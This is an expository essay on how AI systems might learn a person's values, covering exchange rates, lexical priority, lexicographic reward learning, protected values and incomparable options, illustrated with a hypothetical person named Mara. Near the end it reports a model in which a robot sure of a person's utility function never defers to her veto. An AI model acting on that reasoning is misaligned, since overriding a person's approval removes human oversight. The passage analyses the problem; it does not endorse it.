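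Suppose a point of health is worth 1.5 points of financial security to Mara. When offered 4 points of health or 6 of security, she picks each half the time. When offered 4 points of either, she picks health 84% of the time if her choices are steady (σ = 0.4), but 58% of the time if they are erratic (σ = 2).

Varying the amounts solves a problem with simpler records of choice, in which a steady person with mild preferences can look the same as an erratic person with strong ones. The offer at which Mara's choices split evenly gives her exchange rate, and how sharply her choices change on either side of it gives σ. The method still cannot measure how much she cares about everything taken together, because doubling all her marginal utilities would leave every exchange rate the same.

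The researchers estimated all respondents' weights together, assuming that the logarithms of people's weights for an aspect form a bell curve around an average. If a respondent's own answers leave her weight for an aspect unclear, the estimate moves towards that average. Her weights therefore come mostly from her own trade-offs, but partly from other people's.

### What the respondents wanted most

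Family, money and health ranked highest. In conference slides, Benjamin and colleagues list the leading aspects as the health of the respondent's children, of her spouse or partner, and of her parents and siblings, followed by whether the people most important to her are still alive. Among parents, one point of their children's health was worth about 67 points of an average aspect. A point of life satisfaction was worth only about two points of an average aspect. Social status and prestige ranked near the bottom.

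The order is more trustworthy than the figure of 67. The largest ratio anyone was offered was 1 to 8, and the researchers reached 67 by linking many smaller exchange rates and relying on the bell curve. If a parent refused every trade against her child's health, her answers would show only that her exchange rate was probably above 8, and she might have refused no matter how high the ratio was.

Respondents differed a great deal in how they weighted the aspects. Even for happiness, life satisfaction and similar general measures, which were among the aspects they agreed on most, spread factors ranged from 1.84 to 2.59. At a factor of 2, about a third of people would weight an aspect more than twice as heavily as the typical person or less than half as heavily.

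Demographic groups hardly differed by comparison. Women put more weight than men on not feeling anxious, but that was the only notable difference between them. Weights did not differ significantly by education or systematically by income, though parents put more weight on their children and families. If this holds more widely, a system given Mara's age, sex and income could still infer little about her weights, and would have to learn them from her.

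It would also have to keep her weights up to date. For many aspects, people with lower levels valued an extra point more, so Mara's weight on health may rise if her health gets worse. But it would still have to ask her about trade-offs, because her current level of an aspect doesn't show how much she values it. She may have little music in her life because she doesn't care for it, or because the nearest cellist lives two hours away.

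Asking people how important each aspect is would be quicker. In a separate survey by Benjamin and colleagues, average importance ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithms of the estimated marginal utilities. Each step up their standardised importance scale corresponded to a marginal utility about 4.4 times as large. Using the ratings directly as weights would therefore make the gap between the most valued aspects and the rest much smaller than people's trade-offs suggest.

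All these choices were hypothetical, and respondents may have wanted to look like good parents. The researchers asked them which desires people would play down to avoid looking bad. The answers accounted for 15% of the variation in average weights between aspects, and adjusting for this left the ranking mostly unchanged. This adjustment cannot show how the same people would choose if they had to live with the results.

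### What counts as more of a value

A system has to know which routes are more sustainable before it can learn how heavily a driver weights sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as separate problems. A grounding function scores how much each option promotes each value. A value system then combines the scores according to how much each value matters to the agent (the person or program making the choice).

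In their example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower one by highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency, which depends on time, and −2.0 for sustainability, which depends on fuel. The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency has a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the totals are

city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

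The driver takes the highway, although she values efficiency more than speed and the city route would save enough fuel to make up for the lost time.

A learning system has to infer the weights from the choice. The two routes would tie if efficiency had a weight of about 2.67, so her weight must be below that if she chose the highway. If she later accepts a loss of 0.6 on sustainability to gain 0.4 on efficiency, her weight must be above 1.5. Further choices narrow the range, much as changing the hours of television narrowed the range for Mara's exchange rate. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain someone's behaviour.

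The meaning of a weight depends on the unit of the scores it multiplies. If the efficiency scores used a unit half the size, they would double, and a weight of 1 would predict the same choices that a weight of 2 does now. Benjamin and colleagues had a similar problem because points of health and points of purpose have no natural common unit. They repeated their analysis using the spread of respondents' ratings as the unit, and the ranking barely changed.

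The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues takes the weights from the agent's own choices but the grounding from other people. Someone else names the relevant values, and experts then compare how well different options promote each one. The researchers assume that everyone understands each value in roughly the same way. They acknowledge that this can fail, since fairness, for example, might mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work.

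A mistake in the grounding could cause a mistake in Mara's weights. Suppose the experts score friendship by hours spent in company, and Mara leaves a three-hour party to spend one hour with the cellist, whose marriage is ending. The system would record that she gave up friendship for something else, and would lower friendship's weight. More choices of this kind would make the error worse.

| Method | Who supplies the list | What counts as more of a value | Where the weights come from |
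|---|---|---|---|
| The 2014 survey | The researchers | Respondents' reading of "slightly", "somewhat" and "much" higher | All respondents' choices, pooled |
| Benjamin and colleagues | The researchers | Each respondent's own ratings from 0 to 100 | Her own choices, adjusted towards the average |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Someone who identifies the values beforehand | Experts' comparisons, which everyone shares | Each agent's own choices |

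Of the three, the 2025 survey leaves the most to the person, because she decides what a point of friendship is. But a system cannot score a new option until she says how many points it would add, whereas a system with a grounding function can score a new route at once. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method only in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of route choice on a road network based on Shanghai's, so it is unclear how well their weighted sums would describe real people.

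### Who chooses the list

In all three methods, someone other than the person chooses which values the questions mention. A value the questions omit cannot receive any weight, which is a serious objection to the claim that her trade-offs alone set the weights.

Economists can reduce the problem by making the list very long. Benjamin and colleagues started with more than 2,000 aspects and selected the 126 because researchers or statistical agencies already used them, because they helped to cover everything people might care about, or because people often trade them off in daily life. Respondents could then overrule the researchers' sense of what matters. For example, they gave a modest weight to life satisfaction, a favourite measure in research on well-being. They could also tick a box to say that a choice made no sense, for instance because an aspect did not apply to them or two aspects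 always went together.

A longer list also makes double counting more likely, because its items overlap. For example, the happiness of Mara's family is part of their overall well-being.

The wording of the instructions, which Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reproduce in a web appendix, also affects how the weights should be interpreted. For public matters, such as trust between citizens, the researchers asked respondents to imagine moving with their loved ones to one of two planets, each exactly like Earth except for the change described in one of the options. Both planets would exist whichever they chose. The researchers also told respondents to ignore the effects on anyone else, so the low weights on national and global public goods are weak evidence of how much people care about strangers.

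Respondents could give a listed aspect a low weight, but they could not add one that the researchers had missed. A system that serves one person could let her add aspects. Suppose Mara tells it that she also cares about keeping her word, and that she had promised the cellist she would come. The system can then ask how much television she would give up for an hour of playing if she had made no promise. If she answers 1.5 hours, the promise accounted for the other hour in her original rate of 2.5, which the system had attributed to music.

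## The view that some values outrank any amount of others

An exchange rate implies that enough of one good makes up for the loss of another. For some pairs of goods, people say that no amount would be enough. To represent that judgment literally, a value model needs several scales in order of priority, where a lower scale matters only when the options tie on every higher one. This is called lexical, or lexicographic, priority, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letters and compare the second letters only when the first ones match.

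### Mill's claim

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill writes that one pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both well prefer it and "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure". Alexander (2020) quotes this passage in *The Archimedean trap* as an objection to Bentham's arithmetic.

The philosopher Roger Crisp gives a test case for this view in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), quoted on the BLTC Research website. An angel offers a soul the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will be successful, cheerful and popular, and will die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as the soul likes. If a year as Haydn is worth 1,000 units and a year as the oyster is worth 1, Bentham's sum favours the oyster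 once it lives more than 77,000 years. Someone who would choose Haydn however long the oyster lived has to reject the sum or change the numbers in it.

Scholars disagree about how strong Mill's claim is. Riley (2008), in *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part I*, argues that if pleasure is the only good, Mill's claim requires one kind of pleasure to be infinitely superior to another. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that people can trade quality against quantity, as they do with wine, and that Mill is not committed to lexical priority. Mill's wording leaves some room for this reading, because he limits the quantity to what people's "nature is capable of", and a person can watch only a limited amount of television. A system could represent Mara's higher pleasures with a high exchange rate if Saunders is right, but Riley's reading rules out any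 finite rate.

### Strong and weak superiority

In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) distinguish two kinds of superiority. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. If even five minutes on the phone with her brother are worth more to Mara than a lifetime of television, his company is strongly superior to television. If she would trade the phone call for a good film but would not trade ten afternoons with him for any number of films, his company is only weakly superior to films.

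James Griffin considered a relation weaker than lexical priority as a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Jensen (2008), in *Millian Superiorities and the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that this middle position is unstable. If value is additive, so that each unit of a good adds as much as the one before, weak superiority implies strong superiority. Suppose ten afternoons with a brother beat any amount of television (weak superiority). If one afternoon were worth no more than 50 hours of television, ten would be worth no more than 500, and 501 hours would beat them. So a single afternoon must also beat any amount of television (strong superiority).

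If value is not additive, Jensen argues, weak superiority is not a radical difference in value at all. Suppose the first hour of television is worth 2 units to Mara and each further hour is worth 2% less than the one before. The total for n hours is

100 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

which gets closer and closer to 100 without reaching it. If reconciliation is worth 150, no amount of television can match it, although it is worth only one and a half times as much as an endless supply.

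With a bounded value like this, a system can accept Mill's claim about quantity and still use a single scale. According to *On Millian Discontinuities*, both kinds of superiority violate the Archimedean axiom, which says that enough of any valuable thing is better than any other thing. Bounded values violate this axiom, which concerns amounts, but they satisfy the continuity axiom of expected utility, which concerns probabilities. With the numbers above, an even chance of reconciliation is worth 75 units, so Mara would trade it for 69 hours of television, though she would not trade a certain reconciliation for any amount of television.

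### Utility as an ordered list

A stronger version of the view extends the priority to chances, so that Mara would not give up even a small chance of reconciliation for television. This violates the continuity axiom. Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954 what happens to expected utility without that axiom, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states his theorem. If a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, her utility is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. To compare two lotteries, a system calculates the expected value of each number in the list. The first expected value on which the lotteries differ decides between them, regardless of the later ones.

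If continuity holds, the list has a single number and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. In a longer list, no exchange rate links one number to the next. For instance, adding ten times the first number to the second changes no rankings, because the second number matters only when two options have the same first number.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two numbers are enough. Their "Safety First" axiom describes one outcome so bad that a lottery with any chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Suppose that permanent estrangement from her brother is such an outcome for Mara. It gets the utility (−1, 0), and every other outcome gets 0 followed by its ordinary utility. The expected value of the first number is then the negative of the probability of estrangement. She should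 therefore choose the option least likely to lead to estrangement, and consider music and television only to break exact ties.

The paper's main contribution is to extend this to decisions made in sequence. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent's action affects which state it will be in next. The researchers assume that past events don't change the agent's preferences about the future, except that some events end the sequence. They then derive a rule for an event followed by an uncertain future:

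first number = first number of the future
second number = (chance that the future avoids disaster) × (reward of the event) + γ × (second number of the future)

where γ is a multiplier that may depend on the event. If Mara watches television for 6 units and the future then has a 0.9 chance of avoiding estrangement, the evening adds 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 to the second number. The disaster has the same utility whatever came before it, so earlier pleasures count only in the futures that avoid it.

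In the paper's example, an agent has four moves, and each move out of certain states has a 0.1 chance of disaster. Under the best policy, the agent gives up the larger reward if the route to it is riskier, but pursues it if both routes are equally risky.

With ordered rewards, as with ordinary ones, a single fixed policy is best from every starting state if the multipliers that discount the future are below 1. A constrained process, in which the agent maximises one reward subject to a limit on another, can lack such a policy, and the agent may also have to choose some actions at random. Most of the theory of planning therefore still holds without continuity. It is less clear whether ordered rewards describe many people's values, and Shakerinava and colleagues say that cases in which objectives cannot be traded off may be less common in practice.

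### Learning the order from choices

A value learning system would also have to learn which of a person's values come first. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) present a method for this, called LORI, in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*. Earlier methods started from a list of attributes and learned only their order, but LORI can also learn how to score the options on each level.

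The method assumes that a person compares two options on her most important reward first. If the difference is too small to matter to her, she moves on to the next reward. For each reward i, the probability that she regards A as significantly better than B is

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ × (rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ)))

Here εᵢ is her tolerance, the lead that A needs before she treats it as significant, and αᵢ is larger for someone whose judgments are more consistent. The same formula with A and B swapped gives the probability that B is significantly better, and whatever probability remains is the chance that she sees no significant difference. With two rewards,

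P(A over B) = P(A better on 1) + P(no difference on 1) × P(A better on 2)

With only one reward and no tolerance, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with an added setting for consistency.

In the researchers' first experiment, both tolerances in the formula were 0.1 and both values of α were about 22. If options A and B score equally on the first reward, the simulated judge has a 10% chance of seeing A as better, a 10% chance of seeing B as better and an 80% chance of seeing no difference. If A then leads by 0.2 on the second reward, the judge has a 90% chance of seeing A as better on that reward, so the probability of picking A is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. If A leads by 0.2 on the first reward instead, the probability is at least 0.9, however far B leads on the second.

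A computer fits the rewards and tolerances the same way it fits Bradley–Terry scores. Nobody has to specify the order in advance, because the candidates include every possible order.

The first experiment simulated cancer treatment. Chemotherapy shrank a tumour but lowered the patient's white blood cell count. The simulated experts wanted the average count to reach 5 and, once it did, wanted the tumour as small as possible. The researchers fitted LORI to 1,000 comparisons between courses of treatment and tested it on 1,000 more. It predicted 92.4% correctly, compared with 89.1% for T-REX, a similar method with a single reward. The simulated experts also preferred the treatment policy based on LORI's rewards to the clinicians' policy 71.5% of the time. They preferred T-REX's policy to the clinicians' 65.7% of the time, and the best possible policy 75.1% of the time.

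Since the researchers generated these choices from an ordered model, LORI had an advantage. When they generated the choices from a single weighted sum instead, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 96.9% for LORI and 97.0% for T-REX. LORI is flexible enough to fit both kinds of choices, so a good fit is not evidence that someone's values are ordered. A system would have to show that the ordered model predicts the person's choices better than a single reward does.

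The second experiment used real decisions about liver transplants in the United States, with 4,070 patients, 3,942 organs and about 2.45 million comparisons. The researchers measured need by how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and benefit by how many days of life the organ would add. T-REX gave each day of need the same weight as about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the differences. LORI put need first, with a tolerance equivalent to about 65 days. The researchers report that when the difference in need exceeds this tolerance, no difference in benefit can outweigh it. This matches the American system, which offers organs to the sickest patients first and then lets their clinicians decline an organ in the hope of a better one.

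The fitted weights fall slightly short of strict priority. LORI's first reward gives need a weight of 0.0139 and benefit a weight of 0.0001, so even on the top level about 139 days of benefit offset one day of need. Strict priority would require a weight of exactly 0 for benefit. The data also describe an institution with a written rule, and a person is unlikely to be as orderly. Although LORI can learn its own scores, the researchers restricted it to need and benefit here, so it did not identify these criteria itself.

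A model of a person's values may not need many levels. In another simulation, the researchers gave an agent ten ordered rewards. Predictions improved sharply when LORI used two or three rewards. They stopped improving after seven because few choices were close enough on the higher rewards for the lowest ones to matter.

More recent methods tend to address how to act on an order of values that a developer has already chosen. *SPA* (2025) trains language models to put one aim before another, such as harmlessness before helpfulness. *LPPG-RL* (2025) trains agents on ordered rewards without the thresholds that developers of earlier methods had to tune to each reward's scale. Neither method would learn from Mara's choices what she puts first.

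### What a refusal shows

Suppose Mara refuses to give up a guaranteed reconciliation for 1,000 hours of television, worth 2 units an hour. If every hour counts equally, reconciliation is worth more than 2,000 units to her, far above the 150 that her pleasure totals gave. If she refuses a million hours, the lower bound rises to two million. However many offers she refuses, some finite value fits all of them. The bounded model also fits, since it predicts that she would refuse any amount of television.

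If Mara knowingly accepts one such offer, and not by mistake, she does not give reconciliation strict priority. Finite data can therefore refute the strict view but never prove it.

A very large number can sometimes replace infinity. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that when the environment is known and fixed, a simpler single reward may be enough for a particular task. If every option that improves the chance of reconciliation does so by at least 0.001, and television can never bring more than 10 units, then any value above 10,000 for reconciliation produces the same choices as strict priority.

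Alexander gives an example in which a large number fails to stand in for an infinite reward. A red button always gives 1 unit of reward. A blue button gives an infinite reward on the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th presses, and so on. An agent that values the infinite reward correctly should keep pressing blue. If the developer replaces infinity with 1,000,000, the agent will eventually face a wait of 1,048,576 presses for the next blue reward, and it will get more by pressing red. The developer could raise the blue reward each time, but only by working out the right answer beforehand and writing it into the reward. The example is artificial, and few human decisions resemble it, but it shows that which number is safe depends on the choices the system will face. Those choices may not be known in advance if the system acts over a long period.

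### Small changes in probability

Strict priority has its strangest consequences under risk. Suppose writing one more letter would raise the chance of reconciliation from 0.500 to 0.501. If reconciliation has strict priority, Mara should write the letter even if it means giving up all the television she would ever watch. She should then look for something else that might add another 0.001. Since almost anything she does could affect the chance slightly, music and television would hardly ever influence her decisions.

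A value of 2,000 units would fit Mara's refusal of the 1,000 hours almost as well, but it would make the same letter worth only 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 units, or one hour of television. A system can use this difference to find an upper bound on the value of reconciliation. If Mara wouldn't give up ten hours of television (20 units) for an extra 0.001 chance of reconciliation, then reconciliation is worth less than 20,000 units to her, provided she weights probabilities as expected utility theory assumes. Questions about small chances can therefore test a claim of strict priority in a way that larger and larger offers of television cannot.

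Defenders of priority can reply that Mara ignores such tiny differences. This is what the tolerances in LORI are for. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) describes a simple version called a lexicographic semiorder, in which a person decides by the most important attribute on which the options differ noticeably. But tolerances can make her preferences run in a circle. Suppose Mara ignores differences of less than 0.01 in the chance of reconciliation and has three options:

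| Option | Chance of reconciliation | Television |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 6 hours |
| B | 0.506 | 4 hours |
| C | 0.512 | 2 hours |

Mara prefers A to B and B to C, because the chances are close and she gets more television. But she prefers C to A, because a difference of 0.012 is too large to ignore. Someone could then use a money pump against her. Hüyük and colleagues give a similar circle as an example of preferences that no single reward can represent. If real people choose this way, a model with tolerances will predict their choices better, but a system that acts for Mara still needs a way to handle the circle.

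It could compare every option with the best one available. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps all actions that come within a small margin of the best on the first objective, then chooses among them by the next objective. With a margin of 0.01, this removes A and picks B. But if C becomes unavailable, A is close enough to the best remaining option and wins, so losing an option that Mara wasn't going to choose changes what she gets.

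A fixed threshold avoids both problems. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a procedure in which every action that scores high enough on the first objective goes through to the next. If none does, only the best go through. If Mara thinks a 0.4 chance of reconciliation is good enough, all three options pass and she gets A, which has the most television. The simulated cancer experts had a threshold of this kind, since they ignored any rise in the average blood count above 5. Below the threshold, however, the first objective still has strict priority, so a rise from 0.399 to 0.400 outweighs any amount of television. The paper also acknowledges that the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary. A threshold for one person's values would have to come from that person.

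### A chain of small steps

Another objection concerns the pleasures between a higher and a lower one. Suppose a list of pleasures runs from reconciliation down to television, each only slightly worse than the one before. If reconciliation is better than any amount of television, it seems that some pleasure on the list must be better than any amount of the next, even though the next is only slightly worse.

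Rabinowicz and Arrhenius show in *Millian Superiorities* that this is wrong for strong superiority but right for weak superiority. The claim about weak superiority is easy to prove. Suppose there were no break, so that for any amount of one item, some amount of the next was at least as good. Then some amount of the second item would match reconciliation, some amount of the third would match that, and so on down the list, until some amount of television matched reconciliation. This contradicts the starting assumption.

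An example with three kinds of evening shows why the break can be less drastic than it seems. More evenings of the same kind always add value, but by a shrinking amount, so each kind has a limit:

| Evening | Value of one | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|
| With her brother | 10 | 100 |
| With a colleague | 8 | 60 |
| Watching television | 6 | 9 |

One evening with her brother is worth 10 to Mara, which is more than any number of evenings watching television, since those can't total more than 9. But enough evenings with a colleague are worth more than one with her brother, and enough evenings of television are worth more than one with the colleague. So the steps from brother to colleague and from colleague to television involve only weak superiority, not strong. For example, enough evenings with her brother total more than 60, which no number of evenings with the colleague can reach.

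The argument therefore has little force against someone who accepts bounded values. It is a bigger problem for someone who thinks value adds up without limit, because weak superiority then implies strong superiority, and some item must be infinitely better than its close neighbour.

Such a person could question the reasoning that links the steps. *Many valued logic sequence arguments value theory* examines whether these arguments still work under weaker forms of transitivity. Some of these forms make the arguments invalid, and the author finds almost all of the others intuitively problematic. But a few moderately strong forms might be acceptable and would still support the argument. Giving up ordinary transitivity would create another problem for a value learning system, since both expected utility and Hausner's theorem depend on it.

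### Values that people call absolute

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react to what they call taboo trade-offs, in which a sacred value, one people regard as absolute, is exchanged for an ordinary one, such as a life for money. Participants judged a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend money on an operation to save a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, they thought better of him for taking his time.

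Values are harder to learn from trade-offs when people refuse to consider the trade-offs. If a system asks Mara how many hours of television would make up for never seeing her brother again, she may refuse to answer because considering the question seems disloyal. Her refusal would then be evidence that the relationship matters to her, but not that it has infinite weight.

In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call a value protected if people say they would not trade it for any benefit. They asked people about actions such as destroying natural forests. Those who rejected all trade-offs also tended to think that the amount of harm was irrelevant, and to be concerned about their own part in the action, not only its results. Baron and Spranca suggest that protected values come from rules about what one must not do.

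Lexical priority is a poor model of such a rule. If preserving forests had lexical priority for a person, saving two would be better than saving one, and she would have to spend every spare hour making it slightly less likely that anyone destroys a forest. Someone who believes that she must not cut down a forest doesn't have to accept either conclusion. Similarly, Mara might refuse any payment to break off contact with her brother without being willing to give up everything for another 0.001 chance of reconciliation. A system could represent her refusal as a limit on what it may do for her and still give reconciliation a finite value when it compares the remaining options.

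In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner found that many people stopped calling a protected value absolute after being asked to think of cases in which the benefits might be great enough to justify giving up some of it. People were also more willing to make a trade-off when the harm to the value was small and unlikely, though strict priority would rule out even those trade-offs. Baron and Leshner conclude that people often state such values without having thought of the exceptions. However, their questions were hypothetical and mostly concerned public moral issues, so the results are weaker evidence about a private commitment like Mara's to her brother.

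## The view that some values cannot be ranked against each other

Someone can refuse to trade one good for another without ranking either higher. She may have no preference between them and still not regard them as equal, in which case they are incomparable. If the quartet and the visit are incomparable for Mara, there is no exchange rate between them and neither has lexical priority.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, retells a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. He had a good idea of how much he could contribute as a soldier and how miserable his mother would be without him, but he found neither option better. Wang thinks perfect forecasts would not have helped, because the difficulty was in weighing the two options against each other.

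### The small-improvement argument

Being unable to rank two options looks much like being indifferent between them. Philosophers usually distinguish the two by making one option slightly better. Suppose Mara cannot rank the quartet against the visit, and the cellist then offers her 20 euros to play. She prefers the quartet with 20 euros to the quartet without. If the quartet and the visit were equally good, anything better than the quartet would also be better than the visit, so she would prefer the paid session to the visit. But she still cannot rank those two. The quartet and the visit were therefore not equally good, and since neither was better, her preferences violate completeness.

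The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument back to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published a version he credited to Howard Raiffa. In Joseph Raz's later example, a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist finds neither better than the other. A slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one.

A person with a single scale of value can give the same answers if she cannot detect small differences. Suppose Mara notices a difference only if it is larger than 1 unit, and the quartet is worth 9, the visit 9.8 and the paid quartet 10.5. She notices that the paid quartet is better than the unpaid one, but she cannot tell the visit from either. A second payment of the same size tests this explanation. It raises the quartet to 12, which is noticeably better than the visit. Two noticeable improvements in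 a row always add up to more than twice the threshold, so no other option can be within the threshold of both the original and the twice-improved one. If Mara still cannot decide after the second payment, a single scale with a fixed threshold does not describe her. A single scale could still fit if her threshold is wider for unlike things, such as music and family, than for sums of money.

### Why she might be unable to rank them

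The simplest explanation is that Mara has a preference, or is indifferent, without knowing it. If so, she has a reason to look for evidence, perhaps by phoning her brother or imagining Sunday evening after each choice. Once she has that evidence, her answers should settle, and she may see some earlier picks as mistakes.

Raz's explanation is that neither option is better and they are not equal, so there is nothing for her to find out. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that two options can be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equal.

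Chang supports this with a chain of small steps. In a series of quartet sessions, each is slightly worse than the one before, and the last is half an hour of scales with strangers. That last session is clearly worse than the visit, so the two are comparable. According to Chang, a small change of this kind cannot make two comparable options incomparable, so the original session must be comparable with the visit too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". A similar argument would show that removing one grain at a time never turns a heap of sand into something else.

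Vagueness may also explain the original puzzle. Just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, there may be no exact payment at which the quartet becomes better than the visit.

*The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy, and Chang grants that the test alone does not rule out vagueness.

Parity and Raz's incomparability are hard to tell apart in a single choice, since Mara could reasonably pick either option in both cases. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) looks for the difference in a series of choices. Suppose Mara gives up the paid quartet for the visit, then gives up the visit for the unpaid quartet. Each swap seems permissible, but she ends up 20 euros worse off than if she had kept the paid quartet. Swaps between equally good options could never leave her worse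 off. Chang argues that if the options are on a par, Mara may choose either at first, but once she has turned down the paid quartet, she may no longer take the unpaid one. If they are incomparable in Raz's sense, reason does not settle either choice.

| Explanation | How the quartet and the visit are related | What Mara would tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | They are equally good | Let any payment she notices settle the choice |
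| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but she doesn't know which | Look for information, and settle once she has it |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | Stay undecided despite information, with no sharp payment at which she changes |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Pick either, but refuse a later swap that leaves her with less than she turned down |
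| Raz's incomparability | No relation of value holds between them | Pick either or put off the choice, with no reason to favour one |

The last two rows are weak evidence in practice. Someone who thinks the options are incomparable in Raz's sense might also refuse the second swap, just to avoid losing 20 euros. A value model can represent both cases in the same way, because in both Mara has no preference between the options but is not indifferent.

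### Several utility functions that must agree

Robert Aumann studied expected utility without the completeness axiom in 1962. He showed that a single utility function can still respect all of a person's preferences, but that it also ranks pairs she does not rank. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of functions can represent her preferences exactly, provided they meet the other axioms, with a suitable form of continuity. She ranks A at least as high as B if and only if

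E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every function u in the set

where E[u(A)] is the expected utility of A. If the functions disagree, she has no ranking. If the set contains only one function, this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem again.

Two functions are enough for Mara. Suppose both value the quartet at 9 and 20 euros at 1, and both count the tense afternoon as −4. They differ only on reconciliation, which is worth 20 on the first function and 36 on the second. With a 0.5 chance of reconciliation, the values are

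| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Quartet | 9 | 9 |
| Quartet and 20 euros | 10 | 10 |
| Visit | 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6 | 0.5 × 36 − 4 = 14 |

Both functions rank the paid quartet above the unpaid one, but they differ on whether either ranks above the visit. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A payment of more than 100 euros would settle the choice by raising the quartet above 14, as would a charge of more than 60 euros for playing, by lowering it below 6.

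A system could learn the two values of reconciliation from Mara's own trade-offs. It would vary the chance of reconciliation, as in a standard gamble, but look for two points instead of one. She prefers the visit when the chance is above 0.65 and the quartet when it is below about 0.36. The first point gives reconciliation a value of (9 + 4) / 0.65 = 20, and the second gives it a value of 36. If the two points coincided, she would have an ordinary exchange rate.

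The set differs from Dewey's pool of possible utility functions, which are guesses about one true function. If two guesses were equally likely, a learner would average them, value the visit at 10, and rank it above the unpaid quartet. But if both functions describe Mara, their average represents values that she does not hold.

Both of Mara's functions rank the visit with a gift of 20 euros above the same visit without the gift. Storing a range for each option might seem simpler, but Joshua Gert's rule for comparing ranges does not give this ranking. On his rule, one option is better than another only if its whole range is higher. The range is 6 to 14 without the gift and 7 to 15 with it, so the ranges overlap and the rule fails to rank the visit with the gift higher.

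Chang shows that, under some plausible conditions, only one rule for comparing ranges allows parity. Under this rule, one option is better than another if its range is at least as high at both ends and the ranges are not identical. She doubts this rule as well. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par for taste. A mixture of any two might be better than either of them alone without being better than the third. The rule cannot represent this, because three ranges on a par must be nested, and anything better than the widest and the narrowest is also better than the one in between. Three utility functions, one for each juice, can represent it if each gives 3 to any drink that contains its juice and 0 to any other.

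*Plural Utility* (Sen, 1981), a paper in welfare theory, treats utility as a vector of distinct components instead of a single amount. In Hausner's ordered list, a difference in the first number can outweigh any differences in the others, but no component of Sen's vector has priority, and Mara has a preference only where the components do not conflict.

### What happens when she has to pick

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what a learner would infer from someone who has to choose between two options that she cannot rank. They assume that she combines her two functions into a weighted sum, but that the weight varies a little each time. The probability that she picks A over B is then approximately

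Φ[(t × g₁ + (1 − t) × g₂) / (τ × |g₁ − g₂|)]

Here g₁ and g₂ are A's leads over B on the two functions, t is the average weight on the first function, and τ is the spread of the weight around that average. Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

The quartet leads the visit by 3 on Mara's first function and trails by 5 on her second. If t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, she picks the quartet about 11% of the time. With a payment of 20 euros she picks it 50% of the time, and with 40 euros about 89%. Her picks vary because her two functions rank the options in opposite orders, not because she makes mistakes. When both functions favor the same option, as they do about being paid, she picks it every time. A learner that assumes a single utility function would instead infer that she values the visit at 20 euros more than the quartet and often makes mistakes.

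The misreading can affect who makes the decision. Benavoli and colleagues model a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or let a person approve or veto its plan. If the robot is certain about her utility function and believes she makes errors, it never defers to her, because it expects her errors to make the outcome worse. If a rational person can instead report that two options are incomparable, deferring to her is never worse than acting or doing nothing. Forced choices do not always prevent deference, because a robot that tracks its own uncertainty may also defer to someone who seems to make mistakes.

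The result depends on the weight changing from one choice to the next. If Mara always used the same weight, her forced picks would be consistent, and the learner would infer a precise exchange rate that she does not have.

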